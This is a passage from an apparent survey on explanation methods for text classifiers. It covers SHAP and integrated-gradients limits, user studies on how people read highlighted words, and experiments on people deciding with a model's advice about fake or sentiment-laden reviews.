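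Suppose a classifier looks only at the number of exclamation marks in a review. It is 70% confident that a review with five of them is fake, and its average confidence over the baseline reviews is 50%. Completeness then requires the score to be 0.2. A sixth exclamation mark could raise the confidence to 80% or lower it to 60%, and the score would be 0.2 in both cases as long as the average stayed at 50%. The score therefore doesn't show how a small change to this review would affect the classifier's confidence, because it depends on reviews that are very different from this one.

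Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader as someone who has to choose between two answers, for instance whether increasing a feature a little will raise or lower the output. The reader may use any rule to get from the scores to an answer. Let $p_{\text{raise}}$ be the rule's lowest probability of being right among all the models for which the answer is "raise", and $p_{\text{lower}}$ its lowest probability among those for which it is "lower". Then

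$$p_{\text{raise}} + p_{\text{lower}} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit. The same limit applies when testing whether the output reacts to the feature at all. A score of zero does not guarantee that the model ignores the feature.

The proof requires that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range in question. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to include ones that behave in either way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size form such a class.

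The theorem concerns the worst case, so SHAP could still be useful on some trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with networks trained on tabular data and images, and SHAP and integrated gradients still did little better than guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. Bilodeau and colleagues did not test text classifiers, but integrated gradients found many of the words that Bastings and colleagues planted, which shows that complete and linear scores can be informative about a real network.

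The theorem as stated also doesn't cover text, because a word is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to features with more than a few discrete values, but that still excludes words. A similar problem still arises, because a feature can have the same SHAP score in two models even though removing it would have opposite effects, as with Lundberg and Lee's sickness score.

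The theorem does not apply to every question. If the model is linear, the scores recover its behaviour. For extremely small changes to a feature, the plain gradient gives the right answer, while SHAP and integrated gradients can still fail. This is of limited use for text, since a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. The most useful exception is testing the classifier directly. To see what happens without "Posting", a user can delete it and run the classifier again, as participants in the hotel review experiment did with their own edits. Deleting each word in turn from a 20-word text takes 20 queries, far fewer than LIME's 5,000, but misses effects that appear only when several words change together. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the exact question first, then querying the model repeatedly to answer it.

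### People looking for faults

Attribution methods have a mixed record of finding planted words, which matters most to developers who want to repair a classifier. In 2016, crowd workers made such repairs by deleting suspect words from the training texts, but this approach suits neural networks less well. In *FIND* (2020), Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni had people switch off parts of the network instead.

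FIND uses the features that a text classifier computes just before its final layer. Users see a word cloud of the words and phrases that activate each feature, and say which class the cloud fits. If a feature that counts towards "negative" has a cloud full of praise, something is wrong, and the user can disable the feature. The program then cuts the feature's connection to the output, leaves the earlier layers as they are and retrains the final layer on the original data. People using FIND improved convolutional networks trained on biased data, or on data unlike the test texts.

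As in 2016, users of FIND need only decide whether some words belong with a class, without understanding how the network combines its features. This works well when the words behind a fault look irrelevant to the class. But in hotel reviews, "Chicago" looks irrelevant and is a real sign of a fake, so a sensible user might well disable that feature and make the classifier worse. The approach is also harder to apply to BERT, whose final numbers mix information from the whole text and may not correspond to any recognisable group of words.

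*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) describes a small study that comes closer to a planted-shortcut test with people. The researchers inserted artificial cues into IMDb reviews and asked nine graduate students in machine learning and language processing to identify what had caused particular wrong predictions. The students could query the model, and they saw explanations that highlighted words, showed the training reviews that most influenced the prediction, or combined the two. The researchers recorded how often students identified the cue, how many queries they made and how long they took.

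Students spent the least time and made the fewest queries when they saw only influential training reviews, mostly because they gave up early. They had to compare several long texts and guess what these had in common. Highlighting narrows the search to a few words, as it did for the crowd workers in 2016. The study had nine participants, all experts from the researchers' own institutions, so it provides little evidence of how often other people would succeed.

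The choice of method may also have held the students back. Bastings and colleagues point out that the automatic tests in the same paper averaged the gradient numbers, the setting that did so badly on BERT in their experiments. They blame the averaging for the method's accuracy of only 12% to 13% in finding single planted tokens in film sentences. In their own test, the length of the gradient found such tokens 99% of the time.

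The study also left out methods that list the words most closely associated with each label in the training data, because these do not explain a particular error. That is reasonable for a study of individual errors, but a developer with access to the training data could use such a list to find a planted token in minutes, without any explanation of the network. The 2016 experiment also lacked this comparison. Attributions have a clearer advantage when the developer cannot see the training data, or when the data contain hundreds of suspicious words and the developer has to examine the network to learn which of them it uses.

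## How readers interpret and act on highlighted words

Readers can misunderstand a classifier even when an attribution method finds every planted word. LIME or SHAP produces numbers, a program displays them as colours or charts, and readers form beliefs about the classifier from the display. Researchers have studied how those beliefs can differ from the numbers, and how people use highlights when a classifier advises them on a decision, such as whether a review is fake.

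### Rating the importance of a coloured word

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 Mechanical Turk workers 150 short sentences each from online reviews. The words were shaded red, with a stronger red for those that had mattered more to a sentiment classifier. For one word in each sentence, workers rated how important they thought it had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

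The researchers had in fact drawn the scores at random, without using a model, so a short, dull word was as likely to be bright red as a long, emotional one. If people judged words only by their colour, nothing else about a word should affect their ratings. The researchers checked this with a regression that can fit curves as well as straight lines and allows for some participants giving higher ratings than others.

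Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings. At the same shade, workers rated longer words as more important than shorter ones, up to about eight letters. They also gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words than to fairly neutral ones, and to words in short sentences than to words in long ones. They rated a word of the same shade lower when other words in the sentence were redder. Ratings also rose gradually over the 150 sentences.

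Some ratings differ from the colours because readers disagree with the explanation, not because they misread it. One worker saw that the full stop after "Room was amazing" was red but rated it only 3 because they didn't see why a full stop would matter. Disregarding the colours is sometimes sensible when the scores are random, so the higher ratings for emotional words may partly reflect people's doubts about the explanation.

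Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German with 25 people and a supposed fact-checking model, then in English with 60 people and real integrated gradients scores from a sentiment classifier. Only colour and word length had significant effects in all three studies. A word's sentiment had no significant effect with the real scores, perhaps because these tend to be high for emotional words anyway. The last study also had fewer ratings for ordinary shading, about 3,000 against 7,442 in the first, so it was more likely to miss a small effect.

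### Bars and corrected colours

The 60 people in the last study saw a third of their sentences with ordinary shading, a third with a bar chart instead of shading, and a third with corrected shading. The bar charts removed nearly all of the effect of word length. This suggests that the effect was visual, since shading a longer word covers more of the screen in red. If people had rated long words higher because they expect them to carry more meaning, the bar charts should have made no difference.

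To correct the shading, a program used the first study's results to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made those words paler or redder. This stopped the ratings from drifting over time but replaced the old effect of word length with a new one that was just as distorting.

Neither format removed most of the other effects. The bars had a fixed top and bottom, so people could have judged each word on an absolute scale. Their ratings still depended on the word's rank within its sentence, so people apparently compare words with each other whatever the format.

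There is no correct rating for a given shade of red, so the study cannot measure how wrong any rating was. Colour mattered far more than anything else, so a reader looking for the most important word in a text will probably find it. The distortions are more likely to matter when a reader compares two words with similar scores or judges the same word across several texts.

### Neighbouring words

People read in phrases, but attributions usually score single words. If "New" is bright red and "York" is pale, it is unclear how important a reader will think "York" was. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, with 100 Mechanical Turk workers and 150 Wikipedia sentences. The workers believed a model was checking whether each sentence was a fact. Sixty-four of them saw random scores, and 36 saw SHAP scores from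 the transformer BART.

When words were coloured by random scores, a moderately coloured word looked more important if the word to its left was redder and the two formed a phrase, and less important if a redder neighbour was unrelated. Psychologists call the shift towards a neighbour assimilation and the shift away from it contrast.

The SHAP scores again produced both effects within phrases, but they came from the word on the right. With random scores, two of the three significant effects were also only just significant (p = .038 and .049). We can therefore be reasonably confident that neighbouring words matter, but we can't safely predict in which direction. Jacovi and colleagues present the study as proof that such effects exist in one realistic setting. The study also confirmed the effect of word length with both kinds of score.

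Their results led them to question whether explanations should keep scoring text word by word. With a single score for "New York", readers would not have to divide the importance between the two words. SHAP's Partition explainer already scores some words together, but its groups can be whole passages.

### Filling in the reasons

Readers can draw a false conclusion from a faithful score. Suppose SHAP correctly finds that "not" lowered the classifier's confidence in "positive" for "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie". Most readers would conclude that the classifier had learned how "not" reverses the meaning of "masterpiece", but "not" could get the same score from a classifier that lowers its confidence in "positive" whenever the word appears.

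Sevastjanova and El-Assady, in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, argue that explanations of language models are especially prone to this. People understand language effortlessly and are rarely aware of how. When an explanation is incomplete, they fill the gaps with their own sense of language, which works very differently from a model's. The paper recommends explanations that check what the user believes and adapt to it, because even a faithful explanation fails if the user won't give up a wrong idea. It is a position paper and tests none of this, but the worker who overruled the red full stop is a small example of what it describes.

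### Putting scores into sentences

If readers supply their own reasons, one remedy is to state the explanation in words. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary coloured text with two kinds of written explanation. For the first, a program inserted the most important words and phrases into ready-made sentences. For the second, the researchers gave GPT-3.5, a language model now long out of date, the text with a score after each word and asked it to describe the scores.

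The scores came from integrated gradients on BERT, which classified film reviews by sentiment and sorted news articles into four topics. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics read each text with its explanation and guessed BERT's prediction. They also rated how easy the explanation was to understand on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Coloured text | Ready-made sentences | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
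| Film reviews: correct guesses | 90.8% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| Film reviews: correct guesses when BERT was wrong | 74.5% | 63.9% | 84.7% |
| Film reviews: ease of understanding | 4.35 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| News: correct guesses | 79.8% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| News: correct guesses when BERT was wrong | 70.2% | 69.4% | 64.5% |
| News: ease of understanding | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |

Participants clearly preferred GPT-3.5's explanations on both tasks, but made better guesses with them only on film reviews. This may be because the film reviews had two classes and the news had four. GPT-3.5 was given BERT's prediction, and its explanations expressed doubt about it for 55% of BERT's errors on film reviews and 23% of those on news. Feldhus and colleagues deleted the predicted class from the explanations, but a reader who sees a favourable review and a remark that the prediction is puzzling can infer that BERT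 predicted "negative". On news, the same remark leaves three possible topics.

The improvement on film reviews may therefore come from GPT-3.5's opinion of the review rather than from BERT's scores. The study had no condition without explanations, so it does not show how much any of the formats helped. Because participants saw the explanation of the text they were guessing about, their accuracy is also weak evidence of what they had learned.

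The written explanations contained errors too. One changed a review's "good premise" to a "bad premise", and on film reviews GPT-3.5 interpreted the negative scores correctly only 72.5% of the time. A current language model would probably make fewer such mistakes. A more lasting problem is that language models invent reasons for the scores, which readers would otherwise do themselves. In 90% of the news explanations and nearly half of those for film reviews, GPT-3.5 mentioned associations, for instance that certain words go with positive emotions. These associations make an explanation pleasant to read, but BERT's scores contain no such information.

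### Labels that nobody can read

In some languages, the charts in SHAP and LIME can display words incorrectly, which makes them hard to read, let alone interpret. These charts rely on Matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library. Before version 3.11.0, released in June 2026, Matplotlib drew the letters of Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew words in the wrong order. It also failed to join the letters of Urdu, Arabic and Persian words.

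*When Explanations Cannot Be Read* measured the damage by running text-recognition software on 200 words per language from the charts. The words came from classifiers of hateful or offensive posts, whose explanations a moderator might want to check. The error rate is the number of single-letter corrections needed to recover the word, divided by the word's length.

| Language | Older Matplotlib | Older, with the usual workaround | Version 3.11.0 | Version 3.11.0, with the usual workaround |
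|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

The workaround replaces the letters with their joined forms and reverses their order before passing the word to Matplotlib. The new version of Matplotlib reverses the word again, so updating it can make charts that use the workaround unreadable without an error message. The remaining errors for Hebrew and Urdu in the new version come mainly from the recognition software, which performs poorly on both even when the letters are correct.

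No human readers took part, and software may be a poor substitute for them in Hebrew. Hebrew letters don't join, so a patient reader could probably decipher a reversed label, as an English reader can work out that "elbirret" is "terrible". Separated and reversed Urdu letters are much harder to recognise. The scores behind the charts were correct throughout, so a test of faithfulness would not have revealed the faulty labels.

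### Judging fake reviews with a model's help

People often see highlights when they are using a classifier to help them make a decision. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, studied such decisions using the collection of genuine and fake hotel reviews that Arora and colleagues later used. A linear support vector machine classified 87% of the test reviews correctly. In every condition, 80 Mechanical Turk workers saw three training reviews and then judged 20 test reviews each.

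In two conditions, workers saw the ten most important words of each review in blue, either all in one shade or in darker shades for more important words. The colours did not show which class a word supported. Both versions improved accuracy slightly but significantly over the control group, which saw only the review, and they did not differ significantly from each other. The gain may have depended on the training reviews. One of these was fake and contained many highlighted uses of "my", and a participant reported looking for the same pattern in the test reviews. Lai and Tan concluded that people need to be taught what highlights mean, and Lai and colleagues later tested tutorials for this purpose.

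Seeing the model's prediction helped much more:

| What workers saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Review only (control) | 51.1% |
| Predicted class | 61.9% |
| Predicted class and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Predicted class and shaded words | 72.5% |
| Predicted class and the model's accuracy (87%) | 74.6% |

Adding highlights to the prediction raised accuracy by more than ten points. To find out why, one can look at how often people followed the model. Suppose a model is right with probability $p$, and a person follows its prediction with probability $t$, regardless of whether it is right. With two classes, rejecting a wrong prediction gives the right answer, so the person's accuracy is

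$$pt + (1-p)(1-t)$$

Workers who saw the shaded words followed 78.7% of the predictions. With $p = 0.87$, the formula gives an accuracy of 71.2%, only about one point below their actual accuracy. So they did well mainly because they usually followed a good model, and hardly at all because they could tell when it was wrong. The two reported figures imply that they followed about 79% of its correct predictions and 74% of its wrong ones. This agrees with Lai and Tan's analysis, which found no significant difference between the two rates in this condition.

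Another group saw the predicted class with randomly chosen words highlighted and followed 73.4% of the predictions, significantly fewer than with the real highlights but significantly more than with the predicted class alone. Even random highlighting seems to make a prediction more convincing, though sensible highlighting has a larger effect.

Statements about accuracy had a similar effect. Lai and Tan told some groups that the model was only 70%, 60% or 50% accurate, but showed them the same predictions as before. Even people told 50%, which is no better than chance, followthe model more often than people who had no information about its accuracy. They apparently took the mere presence of a percentage as a reason to trust the model, but the effect disappeared when the researchers added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times".

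### When the model is no better than the person

Following the model was a good strategy in Lai and Tan's experiment because the model was much more accurate than people. Leaving the decision to the model would have been better still, since it was right 87% of the time and no group of workers got past 74.6%. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that the model alone also did better than people using it in all eight earlier studies of explanations they examined.

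They therefore set up tasks on which people and the model were about equally good, so that each could correct the other. In two tasks, one on beer reviews and one on book reviews, RoBERTa classified each review as positive or negative. The researchers chose 50 reviews for each task so that RoBERTa was right on 84%. The third task used 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test, of which another RoBERTa model answered 65% correctly. About 100 Mechanical Turk workers took part in each condition. They learned after each answer whether it was right and earned a bonus for each correct one.

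One kind of control group worked without help, and the other saw the model's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME highlighted either the words supporting the predicted class or, in different colours, the words supporting each class. LIME could not provide useful explanations for the law school questions, so one of the researchers wrote short arguments for the possible answers, partly based on a preparation book.

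On beer reviews, people working without help were 82% accurate. When shown the model's answer and confidence, they reached 89%, better than people or the model (RoBERTa) alone. Adding LIME's highlights for the predicted class gave 88% (p = .24). Judging by the spread of people's scores, LIME is unlikely to have raised accuracy by even one point. The results were similar on book reviews (p = .22) and law school questions (p = .64). This is good evidence that, on these tasks, explanations added little once people could see the model's confidence.

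The overall change in accuracy was small because two larger effects partly offset each other. On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. RoBERTa was right five times as often as it was wrong, so if highlights made people accept 2% more of its correct predictions and about 10% more of its wrong ones, the total number of correct answers would stay the same.

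Book reviews were an exception, as highlights for the predicted class raised accuracy by 5% on the reviews the model misclassified. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these errors were obvious, so people noticed them and became more cautious. However, the model made only eight errors in each review task, and all participants saw the same ones. The difference between the results for book and beer reviews could therefore be due to a few unusual reviews.

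### Arguments for both answers

One way to discourage people from accepting wrong advice is to show them the evidence against it. In a pilot study with a simpler classifier, explanations had less effect on people's willingness to agree with the model when they highlighted words for both classes. Bansal and colleagues then showed people evidence for both classes when the model's confidence was below about 89%, and only for the predicted class otherwise.

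People became less likely to follow the model when it was unsure, as the researchers had hoped, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Half of the reviews fell below the threshold, and RoBERTa was still right on 18 of those 25. In the formula above, $p = 0.72$ for these reviews, so someone who follows the model less often without knowing which predictions are wrong will give fewer correct answers.

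For some groups, one of the researchers replaced LIME's words with a short, convincing phrase for each class. Participants liked these explanations more, but the participants' accuracy did not differ significantly. The researcher had chosen the phrases by reading the review, so they contained no information about RoBERTa. Similarly, the arguments for the law school answers gave reasons for choosing an answer, but not the model's reasons, and people still accepted the model's answers more readily when they saw these arguments. Perhaps readers also treat LIME's highlights as an argument about the review instead of information about the classifier.

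### Decisions, trust and understanding

Lai and Tan measured decisions by how often people judged a review correctly, and trust by how often they followed the model. The simulation and editing tests were meant to measure understanding, which neither of these measures captures.

An improvement in people's trust in a model, their decisions or their understanding of the model is weak evidence of an improvement in the others. Telling people that a model is 87% accurate made them trust it more and improved their decisions, but taught them nothing about how it works. Random highlights also led people to follow the model more often, though such highlights cannot have taught them anything about how it works. Following an accurate model more often usually improves decisions, but the same increase in trust would make decisions worse if the model were wrong more than half the time.

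Trust can also fall as understanding improves, as it did among the students in the wolf and husky experiment. That was the right reaction to a bad classifier, but people may react the same way to a good one. If a student correctly learns that a fake review detector relies heavily on "Chicago", thinks this is a silly reason, and starts to ignore the detector, the student's decisions will probably get worse.

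Trust is most useful when it is selective, in Lipton's sense. An average can hide that trust is not selective, as it did on the beer reviews. Researchers who test explanations as decision aids should therefore report results separately for the model's correct and wrong predictions. They should also include a group that sees only the prediction and its confidence, since showing these alone produced the whole benefit in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

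### What highlights are good for

Highlights can still direct a reader's attention to part of a text, which is a more modest aim than explaining the classifier. Lai and Tan cite earlier research in which soft highlighting, with stronger colours for more likely areas, helped people search images. Highlights in the text also save readers from looking back and forth between the text and a separate chart, which is why Bansal and colleagues used them.

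Highlights may save time compared with other explanations, though the evidence is limited. In Lai and Tan's study, people who had to compare each review with two similar ones took the longest, 14.4 minutes on average, while those who saw the predicted class and the model's accuracy took 8.3 minutes. Cesarini and colleagues found that LIME's highlights sometimes helped people classify film reviews faster. But a reader can also save time by skipping the rest of the text. Bansal and colleagues describe a review with a favourable first sentence and a negative ending. If only the first sentence is highlighted, a reader may stop there and accept the wrong prediction.

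Highlights are safest where people can check the text for themselves. A moderator looking for a threat in a long post can read the highlighted sentence and judge whether it is one, and it hardly matters why the classifier picked it. If the sentence is harmless, the moderator still has to read the rest, because the classifier may have missed the threat. Readers cannot check a suspected fake review this way, because a highlighted word such as "my" does not show whether the writer stayed at the hotel.
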